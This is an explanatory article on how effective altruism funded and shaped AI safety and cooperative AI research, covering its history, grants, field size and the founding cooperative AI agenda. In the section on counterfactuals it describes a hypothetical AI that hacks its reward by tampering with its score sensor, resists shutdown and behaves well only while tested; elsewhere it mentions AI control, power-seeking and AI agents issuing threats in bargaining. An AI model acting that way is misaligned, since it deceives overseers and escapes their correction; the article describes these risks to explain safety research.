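# Effective altruism's influence on AI safety and cooperative AI research, and the criticism of it

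## What are effective altruism, AI safety and cooperative AI?

Effective altruism is a movement, and a loose set of organisations, whose members use evidence and reasoning to find how money and careers can do the most good. It took shape in the late 2000s among philosophers and charity donors concerned mainly with global poverty, and part of it later turned to artificial intelligence. The movement's donors and members helped build AI safety, which is research meant to prevent harm from AI systems. They also paid for much of the early work on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems and people can cooperate when their aims differ. AI ethics scholars, some researchers close to the movement and American officials have objected to that influence for different reasons.

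### From the drowning child to a movement

Effective altruism descends from an argument the Australian philosopher Peter Singer made in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), a response to the destitution of nine million refugees from East Bengal in November 1971. The essay argues that if people can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it. For example, someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, because muddy clothes hardly matter compared with a death. Most readers agree at once, and Singer then points out that the principle applies no matter how near the child is or how many other people are standing around the pond. On this principle, giving to famine relief is a duty, though most people had thought of it as generosity.

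Readers convinced by this still had to decide where to give. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld faced that question while working in finance, when they and six friends researched charities in their spare time. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, the private foundations they approached refused to share their findings. In 2007 the pair raised $300,000 from former co-workers and started GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good with a donation. Charity evaluation at the time focused on overheads and executive pay, the philosopher Theodore Lechterman told the news agency AFP for an explainer that The Standard carried in autumn 2026.

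The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord made a similar calculation for one person's lifetime. One charity could apparently cure a person of blindness for about £24, so a professor who kept living like a student could pay for some 42,000 cures over a career. *History of effective altruism*, an article on the movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, traces Giving What We Can to that calculation. Ord launched the organisation in November 2009 with the philosopher William MacAskill and the physician Bernadette Young to encourage people to give away at least a tenth of their income. After a year it had 64 members, who had pledged $21 million between them. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers instead of donations.

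The two Oxford groups existed before the name "effective altruism". They needed an umbrella legal entity so that they could hire staff, and *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* describes how 17 people voted on what to call it in December 2011. "Centre for Effective Altruism" beat "Rational Altruist Community" and "Big Visions Network", among others. The founders did not intend the centre to have a public presence, but the phrase "effective altruism" caught on. Also in 2011, GiveWell began working with Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The partnership became Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

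The movement's three main causes today are global health and poverty, animal welfare (especially on factory farms), and catastrophic risks to humanity, including those from AI.

### How effective altruists compare causes

Two malaria charities can be compared by the lives they save per dollar. Malaria and factory farming are harder to set side by side, and for such comparisons effective altruists use a cruder test. Karnofsky developed it around 2013, as EA Forum's *ITN framework* recounts, and the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in 2014. It has three factors. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the problem, tractability is how much progress extra work would bring, and neglectedness is how little others are already doing. In the quantitative form they multiply:

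good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The percentages cancel, which leaves good done per dollar. Take two invented causes, and measure good in years of healthy life:

| | Cause A | Cause B |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by solving the whole problem | 1,000,000 years | 100,000 years |
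| Share of the problem solved by doubling spending | 10% | 1% |
| Current spending | $1 billion | $1 million |
| Good done by doubling spending | 100,000 years | 1,000 years |
| Cost per healthy year | $10,000 | $1,000 |

If cause B is ten times smaller than cause A and ten times harder to make progress on, but cause A already has a thousand times the money, a donor does ten times more good by giving to cause B. This is why effective altruists so often end up in fields that hardly anyone else funds.

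The test has known weaknesses. It suits problems with diminishing returns, where the first dollars achieve the most. If a problem can be solved only by a large concerted effort, neglect is a reason to avoid it. The scores also depend on how broadly a problem is defined. "Malaria" will score better than "global health" because it is an unusually promising part of it. Other people may also have neglected a problem for good reasons. Importance is the most contentious input because it depends on whose welfare one counts.

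### How longtermism led to AI

Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time, draws on that first factor. MacAskill (2019), in *'Longtermism'*, dates the word to a proposal of October 2017, but the idea is older. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that the number of possible future lives is so large that even a slight change in humanity's prospects outweighs almost anything else.

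In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) respond to the objection that nobody can steer events centuries away because the effects of most actions fade or scatter. They grant this for many decisions, but argue that an action today has lasting effects if it shifts the odds between good and bad "persistent states", conditions of the world that would last extremely long once reached. Extinction is one such state, and a world run by a superintelligent AI with fixed goals, whether its own or a dictator's, could be another.

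They then compare spending on AI safety with malaria nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For AI, they assume a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction within a century, and suppose that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would reduce that chance by a hundredth, or 0.001 percentage points. Each $100 then lowers the probability by one in a trillion. If the future holds 10²⁴ lives, their main estimate, $100 does as much good as saving a trillion lives. On their most restricted estimate, 10¹⁴ lives, it does as much good as saving 100 lives, or 4,000 times what the nets achieve.

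The weakest part of the argument is the assumed effect of spending a billion dollars. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists on what AI safety spending achieves, and the 1% is their own guess. On the restricted estimate, AI safety would lose its advantage over bednets if that guess were 4,000 times too high, and without evidence it is difficult to rule out an error of that size. On the main estimate, hardly any error would change the conclusion, but that estimate depends on enormous future populations that may never exist. Greaves and MacAskill also treat neglectedness as crucial to the case. When they wrote, Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, and it spent under $30 million a year on it.

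Many effective altruists were already concerned about AI or the far future in 2014, as well as global poverty. In the movement's first survey that year, respondents could name several causes. According to the EA Forum, 71% chose global poverty, and 54% chose at least one of "far future", "AI risk" and "x-risk" (short for existential risk, the risk of extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential). Opinion shifted only slightly in the following years, but funding changed more visibly. GiveWell had funded only global health before 2014, and by 2022 about 34% of the movement's funding went to longtermist work and existential risk.

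### AI safety, AI ethics and cooperative AI

In its broad sense, "AI safety" covers all research meant to prevent harm from AI systems. The narrower sense, which is the one in dispute, covers only research on severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. A typical question is how people can supervise a system whose work they can no longer check.

AI ethics deals with harms such as discrimination, labour exploitation and concentrated corporate power, mostly from systems already in use. A researcher might ask whether a program that screens loan applicants rejects one ethnic group more often because it learned from decades of biased lending. Roytburg and Miller (2025) write in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that safety researchers tend to trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to social institutions whose inequalities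 the system reproduces.

The two groups rarely write papers together. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors from the same group. The division is less clear than that figure suggests, because they sorted papers using a list of keywords for each group, and about half of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both lists.

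Cooperative AI is the youngest of the three as a named field. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines it as AI research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car needs to cross several busy lanes, and a second car would let it in only if the first commits to moving on rather than staying in the gap. The problem is how a machine can make such a promise credible.

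The two cars are in a mixed-motive setting, where the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Much research on groups of AI systems instead assumes a pure common interest, as with two robots carrying a table. In another mixed-motive case, one software agent is selling a machine for its owner and another is buying for a different owner. The seller would accept anything above $60,000 and the buyer would pay up to $100,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, with a combined gain of $40,000. But a higher price benefits the seller at the buyer's expense, so each agent has a reason to misstate its limit or commit itself to a hard demand. If the seller's agent commits to getting at least $90,000 and the buyer's to paying at most $70,000, there is no sale and the $40,000 is lost. Both agents may have served their owners faithfully, so making each one obedient would not have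 prevented the loss. Dafoe and colleagues argue that problems of trust, deception and commitment arise in such settings, and they warn that the skills that help a machine cooperate can also help it coerce or exclude others.

### The movement and its neighbours

Effective altruism overlaps with several groups and ideas that outsiders often confuse with it. The closest is the rationalist community, which formed from the early 2000s around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the blogs Overcoming Bias and, later, LessWrong. Its members care about reasoning well. Before effective altruism had a name, many of them had already taken up Yudkowsky's warning that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity.

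Longtermism is a moral view rather than a group that people join. Many effective altruists give to malaria charities and don't find longtermism persuasive. Work on AI risk doesn't require it either. MacAskill notes that someone who thinks extinction is likely this century has enough reason to prevent it for the sake of people alive now. The critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres nevertheless group longtermism and effective altruism with five other ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL.

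Some people share the movement's worries but refuse the label. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, says he is not part of the movement, though The Standard notes that Karnofsky was once his roommate and is now married to his sister and co-founder, Daniela. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, quotes a colleague's list of prominent AI safety researchers who are "at the very least EA-adjacent", including Yudkowsky. The movement seems to be everywhere if all these people count as effective altruists, but a count of only those who accept the name would miss a good deal of it.

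### What counts as influence

The movement can affect a research field through money, people, selection rules and ideas. Funding determines who can afford to work on a question. Career advisers, fellowships and employers bring people into a field, and those people bring their interests with them. Selection rules are the criteria funders and researchers use to choose projects; the Cooperative AI Foundation, for instance, lists importance, neglectedness and tractability in its mission statement. Ideas such as longtermism can reach researchers who never took a grant or met an effective altruist.

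Influence here means a difference from what would have happened anyway. Effective altruists apply this standard, which they call counterfactual impact, to charities, and it is fair to apply it to them. Suppose a foundation pays a doctoral student to study bargaining between AI agents. The grant changed little in the field if the university would have paid for the same thesis, but the thesis exists because of the grant if the student would otherwise have worked on image recognition. Often a grant funds work that someone would have done anyway, but some years later.

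Shared membership doesn't show whether effective altruism led people to worry about AI. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2025) reports that highly engaged members rate AI risk higher than less engaged members do. Involvement may persuade people to worry about AI, or people who already worry about it may find the movement congenial and become more involved. Some earlier influence, such as reading Yudkowsky or Bostrom, may also have led people to both. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations. The worry is also much older than these groups, since the computer pioneers Alan Turing and I. J. Good wrote about it in the 1950s and 1960s.

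In the movement's 2019 survey, 22% of respondents said they had switched their focus to the long-term future or existential risk since joining. This is somewhat better evidence because the change came after they joined, but without a comparison group we can't tell how many would have switched anyway. Roytburg and Miller write that effective altruism heavily influenced the course of AI safety, but their data cover who publishes with whom and can't show what the field would have looked like without the movement.

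Whether anyone else would have paid for the work or hired the researchers is more telling, and this has changed over time. When only one major foundation made AI risk a priority, its grants probably had few substitutes. By 2025, according to MacAskill, a technical safety researcher could start at some companies on about $1 million a year, including equity.

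## How did effective altruists help build AI safety as a field?

AI safety work was based mainly at two organizations before effective altruists began to fund it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, at first to build a superhuman AI. The institute turned to the dangers of such an AI around 2005 and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005. The investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn were key early donors, according to the wiki *Timeline of AI safety*, and the work had close ties to transhumanism, the hope that technology will let people overcome their biological limits.

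Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, date the turning point to 2015 and 2016. Their chapter is a narrative review of published sources, including news reports, blog posts and the funders' own pages. They report no interviews of their own and say that interviews and historical research are still needed. The chapter is therefore more reliable on who funded whom, and when, than on what effects the funding had.

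In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, which ran a three-year programme of research grants. Influence over the field then passed from MIRI's circle to people from effective altruism. Campos and Schiff single out Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy and the researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. MIRI's staff expected AI to improve suddenly and thought it would be extremely hard to make safe. The newcomers expected more gradual progress, so they thought it made sense to experiment on existing systems and stay close to the companies that built them.

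### Where the money came from

Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI risk in 2015 and made it a major priority the next year. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky explained the decision using the movement's three tests. He judged the cause extremely important and highly neglected, but his main doubt had long been whether it was tractable. Few projects were ready for a grant, so he first committed his senior staff's time.

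They asked to speak with 35 AI researchers outside their existing network, including sceptics, and spoke with 25. Most of the researchers were broadly sympathetic but had not spent much time on the question. The few organisations working on it were mostly connected to effective altruism, and not many of their staff had experience in mainstream machine learning.

Over the next few years Open Philanthropy funded much of what the field had lacked. In 2016 it funded a new centre at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, who wrote a standard textbook on AI. The Future of Life Institute had helped to win Karnofsky over, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and began annual fellowships for AI researchers in 2018. In 2019 it gave a new policy institute, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology,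 $55 million for its first five years. By 2023 its grants for the field totalled about $330 million.

Three smaller funds worked alongside it. The table shows approximate AI safety funding up to about the end of 2023, based on public grant records.

| Fund | Main source of money | AI safety grants | Share of the four | Median grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $336 million | 78% | $257,000 |
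| Survival and Flourishing Fund, from 2019 | Jaan Tallinn | $53 million | 12% | $100,000 |
| FTX Future Fund, 2022 only | The cryptocurrency exchange FTX | $32 million | 7% | not known |
| Long-Term Future Fund, from 2017 | Small donors and other funds | $10 million | 2% | $25,000 |

The funds in the table were not fully separate, because about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's income in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy. The FTX figure is the amount promised before the exchange went bankrupt in November 2022, and some grantees never got their money or had to return it. Tallinn's share was growing, and in 2023 his fund gave about $30 million, compared with $46 million from Open Philanthropy.

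These records leave out many other donors. In 2021, for example, the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency then worth $665 million, more than all four funds combined had given. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) also implies a much larger total. Donors gave $9 billion to $15 billion for work on climate change in 2023, which Open Philanthropy estimates was about 20 times the philanthropic funding for AI safety and security in 2024. That would put the AI figure at $450 million to $750 million, whereas the three surviving funds gave about $80 million in 2023. One year's growth could hardly explain so large a gap. The two figures are probably based on different definitions of the field, and a funder's "share" depends on which figure is used.

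By the end of 2024, Good Ventures, the foundation of one couple, Moskovitz and Tuna, supplied more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and some organisations got about 80% of their income from it. Open Philanthropy also advised other philanthropists, but its *Request for Proposals AI Governance* says each of them gave "far less".

A funder this large can shape a field by what it declines to fund. In 2024 Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, its chief executive, Berger (2025), calls that rate of spending too slow. He says the organisation struggled to hire senior people who could judge the work and was disappointed by the results of its earlier technical grants. These problems are ordinary in a foundation, but when one donor dominates a field, an unfilled post there can delay a whole line of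 research.

Berger and Oehlsen give some evidence on the other side in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. In its early years, Open Philanthropy was so unsure what would help that it gave grantees wide freedom and funded people who disagreed about the risks. Two groups it supported later reached opposite conclusions on whether language models make a biological attack easier. This shows that Open Philanthropy tolerated disagreement about how large a given catastrophic risk is. It is weaker evidence that it was open to different views about which kinds of harm matter, since the programme concentrated on the highest-stakes risks throughout.

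### From student group to job

The field needed trained researchers as well as money. Karnofsky's plan for 2016 already included "pipeline building", his term for fellowships and other programmes to develop people who understood both machine learning and its risks. No university offered a degree in the subject, and Campos and Schiff point out that funders had to back people without the usual credentials because those credentials did not exist.

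By the early 2020s there was a fairly standard route into AI safety. A computer science student might join a university group such as Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, where friends would send her to an online course run by BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit. An adviser at the career service 80,000 Hours would help her choose between research and policy. If she chose research, she might apply to MATS, a programme that pairs beginners with an experienced mentor for some months. A grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, perhaps $25,000, could then support her while she finished a paper. After that, a nonprofit such as Redwood Research or a company such as Anthropic might hire her.

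Open Philanthropy helped fund most of these steps. It gave money to BlueDot, MATS, the Long-Term Future Fund and Redwood, and gave scholarships and career-transition grants to individuals. Good Ventures' grant record *MATS Research* lists $660,000 for the research expenses of one winter's trainees.

The programmes grew large for such a young field. BlueDot had trained more than 4,500 people by October 2025, and MATS was taking more than 100 a year by 2024. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. This figure doesn't measure how much the training helped, because people who apply to MATS already want such a job and the programme picks the most promising of them. Comparing alumni with applicants who only just missed a place would give a better measure of the training's effect.

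When places are scarce, a student drawn into AI safety by a course often takes one that somebody else would have filled. Around 2025, applications to MATS were rising by about 80% a year, while the number of researchers who went on to do the work was rising by only about 25%. A student recruited in 2017 probably made more difference, because there was hardly anyone to displace.

### How many people worked on it

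Estimates of the field's size are rough and vary with the method. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, a 2022 forum post, collects earlier estimates of about 30 people working full-time on technical safety in 2017, about 50 in 2020 and fewer than 100 in 2021. Its own estimate for 2022 is about 300 technical researchers and 100 people on policy and other non-technical work.

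The post's author started with a list of organisations and looked for the number of researchers at each, preferably on a staff page. If there was none, the author asked an employee, searched for recent publications or fell back on LinkedIn. Two half-time researchers counted as one. The author then went through six months of posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, and added about 80 people who worked alone, at universities or in training programmes.

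The apparent tripling between 2021 and 2022 is therefore partly the result of a more thorough search. Other estimates from 2022 were 150, or a range of 100 to 200. A reader who knew some of the policy institutes reviewed the non-technical list, which then stood at 93, and thought about 55 was more accurate. The post also gives a growth rate of 28% a year since 2000, but this partly results from the author's assumption that every organisation grew linearly from zero to its present size.

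By September 2025, a similar count came to about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers. The number of technical workers had doubled in three years. The number of non-technical workers had grown fivefold, but the newer list is broader and includes the European AI Office and the AI Now Institute, which owe little to effective altruism. It leaves out most Chinese groups and many university researchers who do relevant work under another name. It lists 10 people at Russell's centre at Berkeley, while a member of the centre counts 18.

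According to the forum post, effective altruism had about 2,000 "highly engaged" members in 2021, and 450 of them were working on AI safety. That is more than any count of full-time researchers by then, so it must include students, support staff and part-timers. Even so, effective altruists very likely made up a large part of the field at that point, perhaps most of it.

### How forecasts made the work urgent

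Effective altruists also changed what people in the field thought was urgent, mainly through forecasts of when powerful AI would arrive. The key term is "transformative AI", which Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined roughly as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of it arriving by 2036 at 10% or more.

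That figure supported the decision to fund AI safety in two ways. First, philanthropy often needs decades to build up a field, so a danger that might arrive in 20 years is already urgent for a foundation. Karnofsky wrote that if the chance had been negligible, AI would still have been one of Open Philanthropy's causes, but not such a high priority that year. Second, the figure weakened an objection he had once taken seriously, that the AI of the distant future would work so differently from today's that present research would be useless for making it safe. The sooner transformative AI arrives, the less likely it is to be that different.

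Outsiders could not easily check the 10% estimate because Karnofsky said he could not publish everything behind it. He also worried that his technical advisers and the effective altruism community formed an "echo chamber". From 2019, a team at Open Philanthropy worked to explain the reasoning publicly. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls that the claims his team examined were summarized as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad."

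Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith worked on "soon". Cotra estimated when computers would be powerful enough to train a transformative system, using the human brain as one point of comparison, and Carlsmith estimated how much computation a brain performs. Tom Davidson worked on "fast", asking how quickly AI might go from useful to overwhelmingly capable. He and David Roodman also worked on "big", studying whether AI could make the world economy grow explosively. Carlsmith's report on "bad" examined whether advanced systems would seek power over people. The team modeled its work on GiveWell's public write-ups on malaria nets, so that a careful reader who didn't trust Open Philanthropy could follow the argument and either accept it or say where it went wrong.

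Open Philanthropy made AI a priority in 2016, three years before the team started, so these reports can't have caused that decision. They later provided reasons for it and tested it. They also gave people outside the organisation specific claims to argue with, and Karnofsky's essay series *The Most Important Century* brought many of the ideas to a wider audience.

A sense of urgency didn't automatically lead to grants either. In his account of 2024, Berger describes an organisation that had expected rapid progress earlier than most but was still slow to see what that progress meant for technical research. Berger and Oehlsen say the 10% figure felt very bold in 2016, and they count it among early views that now seem accurate or even conservative. That supports Karnofsky's judgement about AI, but it doesn't show that the money spent because of his forecast reduced any risk.

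### What would have happened without this money?

Effective altruists' contribution to building AI safety as a field varied a good deal between lines of research, because some lines had their own academic or commercial backers and others had almost none.

Robustness research, which tries to make AI systems work reliably on unusual or hostile inputs, had strong roots outside effective altruism. In 2013, researchers at Google and several universities showed that changes to a picture too small for a person to see could make a neural network misclassify it. The finding drew wide academic interest before Open Philanthropy had an AI programme. Companies that sell image recognition also have their own reasons to fix the problem. Effective altruist money came later. Open Philanthropy supplied a quarter of the $20 million that the US National Science Foundation announced for AI safety research in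 2023 and 2024.

Interpretability, the study of how a neural network arrives at its output, also started without the movement's grants. By 2015, Google researchers were making pictures of what individual parts of an image network respond to, and the American defence research agency DARPA launched a programme on explainable AI soon afterwards. Open Philanthropy also funded work in the field, including a $2.6 million grant to the research group EleutherAI in November 2023. But one of the largest efforts developed at Anthropic, which paid for it with investors' money.

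Reward hacking is a more complicated case. A system hacks its reward when it scores well in a way its designers did not intend. Karnofsky describes a future system that learns to make the sensor reporting its score always show a perfect reading, and then avoids being switched off. It might behave well in every test because it doesn't yet know enough about the world to tamper with the sensor. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had warned in 1960 about machines that pursue badly chosen goals, and companies run into milder forms of the problem whenever a product learns the wrong thing. OpenAI did much to develop the best-known partial remedy, which trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour instead of a fixed formula. OpenAI paid for this research, which had a commercial use, as ChatGPT later showed, but people close to effective altruism helped to choose it. Christiano and Amodei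 each led OpenAI's safety team at some point, and in 2016 Karnofsky was already pointing to Christiano's blog posts as a source of problems worth funding.

The same caution applies to universities. Good Ventures' records for July to October 2024 include $1.7 million to the University of Maryland for a test of AI systems' hacking abilities, $863,000 to Princeton, $740,000 to Berkeley and $622,000 to Oxford. Someone who counted only authors' affiliations would classify papers from these projects as ordinary academic work.

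Other lines of work depended on the movement more heavily. The mathematical theory of ideal agents, which MIRI pioneered, had little commercial use. Campos and Schiff list one branch of it, infra-Bayesianism, among the areas that no more than a few dozen people pursue. With Open Philanthropy's support, Redwood Research pioneered what it calls AI control, which means safety measures meant to hold even if a model actively tries to get round them. The British government's AI Security Institute has since taken up the approach. Open Philanthropy also spent about $25 million in 2024 on tests of what AI agents can do, and for years it funded Epoch AI, which publishes data on trends in AI. Companies have some reason to test their own models but less reason to publish figures that let outsiders compare them.

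The courses and fellowships are probably the clearest case. A company gains little from training a safety researcher who may leave for a competitor, and before 2023 few universities or governments saw a need for such researchers.

The movement's money probably made the most difference between 2016 and 2023, when other funding was scarcer. In 2016 Karnofsky knew of no private donor on Musk's scale who was focused on the risks of AI, and Musk had moved on to OpenAI. One of Karnofsky's stated reservations was that well-funded AI companies might end up doing all the useful work, making his grants superfluous. This had partly happened by 2023. Four leading companies were then spending about $32 million a year on their safety teams, by one rough calculation, and the British government had set aside £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI.

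The loss of the FTX Future Fund tested how much the field still needed any one donor. Effective altruists ended up with several hundred million dollars a year less than they had expected, according to *Observations on the Funding Landscape of EA and AI Safety*, though not all of that money was for AI. By September 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, on which many independent researchers relied, was $450,000 a month short. Yet the number of technical researchers roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025. ChatGPT had appeared in the same month that FTX failed, and the attention it brought to AI may have made up for much of the loss. The field's growth is also little evidence of how much it needed Open Philanthropy, which had given ten times as much as the Future Fund and had been giving since 2015.

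## Where did the cooperative AI agenda come from?

Cooperative AI has more mixed origins than the fields Open Philanthropy built up. Computer scientists had spent decades studying how programs bargain and share tasks before effective altruists took an interest. By 2017, a group at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was training agents in situations where their interests partly conflicted. Meanwhile, a small group of effective altruists worried about s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, and came to see conflict between AI systems as one possible cause of such suffering. Between 2018 and 2021, the two groups cited each other and wrote papers together, and by the end of that period the field had a name and a charity to fund it.

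### From negotiating programs to social dilemmas

The academic side of the agenda starts with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In the 1970s and 1980s researchers used it to simulate groups on computers. In the 1990s they began building programs that could trade, bid in auctions or negotiate. Dafoe and colleagues, who review this history in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, credit the computer scientist Sarit Kraus with arguing in 1997 that the field should study agents whose interests partly conflict as well as teams with a single goal.

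The best-known successes of machine learning came in chess, go and two-player poker, which are games of pure conflict, where one side's gain is the other's loss. These games suit researchers because each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain result whatever the opponent does, but a program cannot learn to cooperate by playing them.

Dafoe and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that this emphasis was lopsided. If two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes from best to worst, there are 144 distinct games, and in the great majority the players have some interest in common. They also found that around 10–15% of machine learning papers' citations to multi-agent studies went to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers. Both measures are rough, because the citation count relies on keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma", and the tally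 of possible games doesn't indicate which ones matter in practice.

Some of the researchers who later wrote the paper had already turned to studying cooperation. In 2017 Joel Leibo, Thore Graepel and others at DeepMind published a study of learning agents in social dilemmas, where everyone does better if all cooperate but each has a reason not to. A year later Edward Hughes, Leibo and others reported that agents cooperate better in such dilemmas if unequal outcomes reduce their reward. DeepMind employed these researchers, so the work did not depend on effective altruist grants.

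### How concern about s-risks led to bargaining

The Foundational Research Institute opened in July 2013, according to the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk*. It belonged to the Effective Altruism Foundation, which at first coordinated the movement in German-speaking countries. By late 2018 the foundation was already researching bargaining between AI systems and planned to continue. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Our plans for 2020* gives the reason, listing conflict as a possible origin of s-risks, along with malevolence and accident. For example, one powerful AI system might threaten to cause suffering unless another gives way, then carry out the threat when the other refuses.

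Jesse Clifton, a statistician who specialised in reinforcement learning, turned this worry into a research programme. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he adopted Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI and asked how to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation between such systems. He drew heavily on political scientists who study war. One of them, James Fearon, had argued in 1995 that rational states fight because they can't commit to a settlement, because they have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, or because they can't divide what they are fighting over.

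An example Clifton takes from another political scientist, Robert Powell, shows why indivisible stakes are not enough to explain a war. Two countries claim a territory worth *d* to each of them. Country A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost each side *c*. Fighting is therefore worth *pd* − *c* to A and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* to B. If they instead let a simulator that both trust pick the winner with the same odds, the expected values are *pd* and (1 − *p*)*d*, so each country saves *c*. For example, if the territory is worth $100 million, A has a 60% chance of winning and a war would cost each side $30 million, fighting is worth $30 million to A and $10 million to B. The simulation is worth $60 million to A and $40 million to B.

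The scheme fails if the countries disagree about *p*, or if the loser won't hand over the territory. Clifton therefore focuses on private information and credible commitment, and he expects advanced AI to affect both. Programs that can inspect each other's code might make credible promises that people never could. They could make credible threats in the same way, and each might rush to commit first, like a driver in a game of Chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

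Clifton also took up an idea that Tobias Baumann, later a member of the group's board, had published in 2017. Developers would give an AI system a "surrogate goal", something harmless that it protects as strongly as what its owners value. A blackmailer would then have just as much reason to threaten the harmless thing, and nobody would suffer if the blackmailer carried out the threat.

In March 2020 the institute renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). By then it had moved to London and made Clifton its research director. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) said it left "suffering" out of the new name because academics and others outside effective altruism tended to associate the word with direct charity or activism.

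Clifton's agenda cites the DeepMind papers on social dilemmas as signs that machine learning researchers were becoming interested in cooperation. It also cites a 2018 paper on promoting cooperation among learning agents, which Baumann wrote with DeepMind's Graepel and the computer scientist John Shawe-Taylor. That paper may be the earliest joint work between the two circles. Clifton also notes that his agenda overlaps with the questions Allan Dafoe set out in *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda from the Future of Humanity Institute, where Dafoe ran the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

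### What the founding paper proposed

A first draft of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* existed in August 2019. In June 2020 a statement of the same ideas went out to possible organisers of a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, and the finished paper appeared in time for the workshop that December. Seven of the eight authors worked at DeepMind, including Hughes, Leibo, Graepel and Kate Larson, who was also a professor at the University of Waterloo in Canada. The lead author, Dafoe, did not work there.

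Dafoe and colleagues organise the field around four capabilities, and they use small games to show where each is needed.

The first is understanding. Suppose two researchers, Ana and Ben, are each choosing a problem to work on. Ana is happy with either problem as long as they work together, while Ben cares strongly about one of them. If Ana doesn't know this, she may pick the other problem, and both lose out. Knowing what Ben wants is enough for her to choose the same problem as him.

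People may need to communicate even when they know what each other wants. For example, two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, and a hunter who tries alone does badly. Both want the stag, but neither can be sure what the other expects. One of them only has to say "stag", because a hunter who says it has every reason to mean it. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve, so a driver may pretend not to have heard the other's message.

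Commitment helps where talk is useless. In the Prisoner's Dilemma below, each cell gives Ana's payoff and then Ben's.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ana cooperates | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| Ana defects | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Ana gains 0.5 by defecting whatever Ben does, and the same is true for Ben, so both defect and get nothing. But if Ana can bind herself to cooperate exactly when Ben does, Ben gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so he cooperates.

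Institutions, the last of the four, are the norms, contracts and laws that change the players' incentives. If Ana and Ben meet repeatedly, a norm of copying the other's last move can make cooperation the better choice for each of them. A court that fines whoever breaks an agreement can do the same even if they meet only once.

In the section on understanding, Dafoe and colleagues come close to the s-risk group's interests when they mention programs that cooperate after reading each other's source code. They cite a 2014 paper on this by Yudkowsky, Christiano and others, and Clifton cites a companion paper by the same people. Ideas from the rationalist community had thus reached DeepMind's researchers, and this did not require a grant from an effective altruist fund.

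### The harm that cooperation can do

Dafoe and colleagues devote a section to the ways their research could backfire. Cooperation can hurt outsiders, as when criminals use reputation systems to trade safely with each other, or when pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high without communicating. Cooperative skills are also hard to separate from coercive ones, because understanding a partner's needs means understanding its weaknesses, and an agent that can make believable promises can also make believable threats. Coercion can't be removed entirely, because cooperation often depends on punishing those who cheat.

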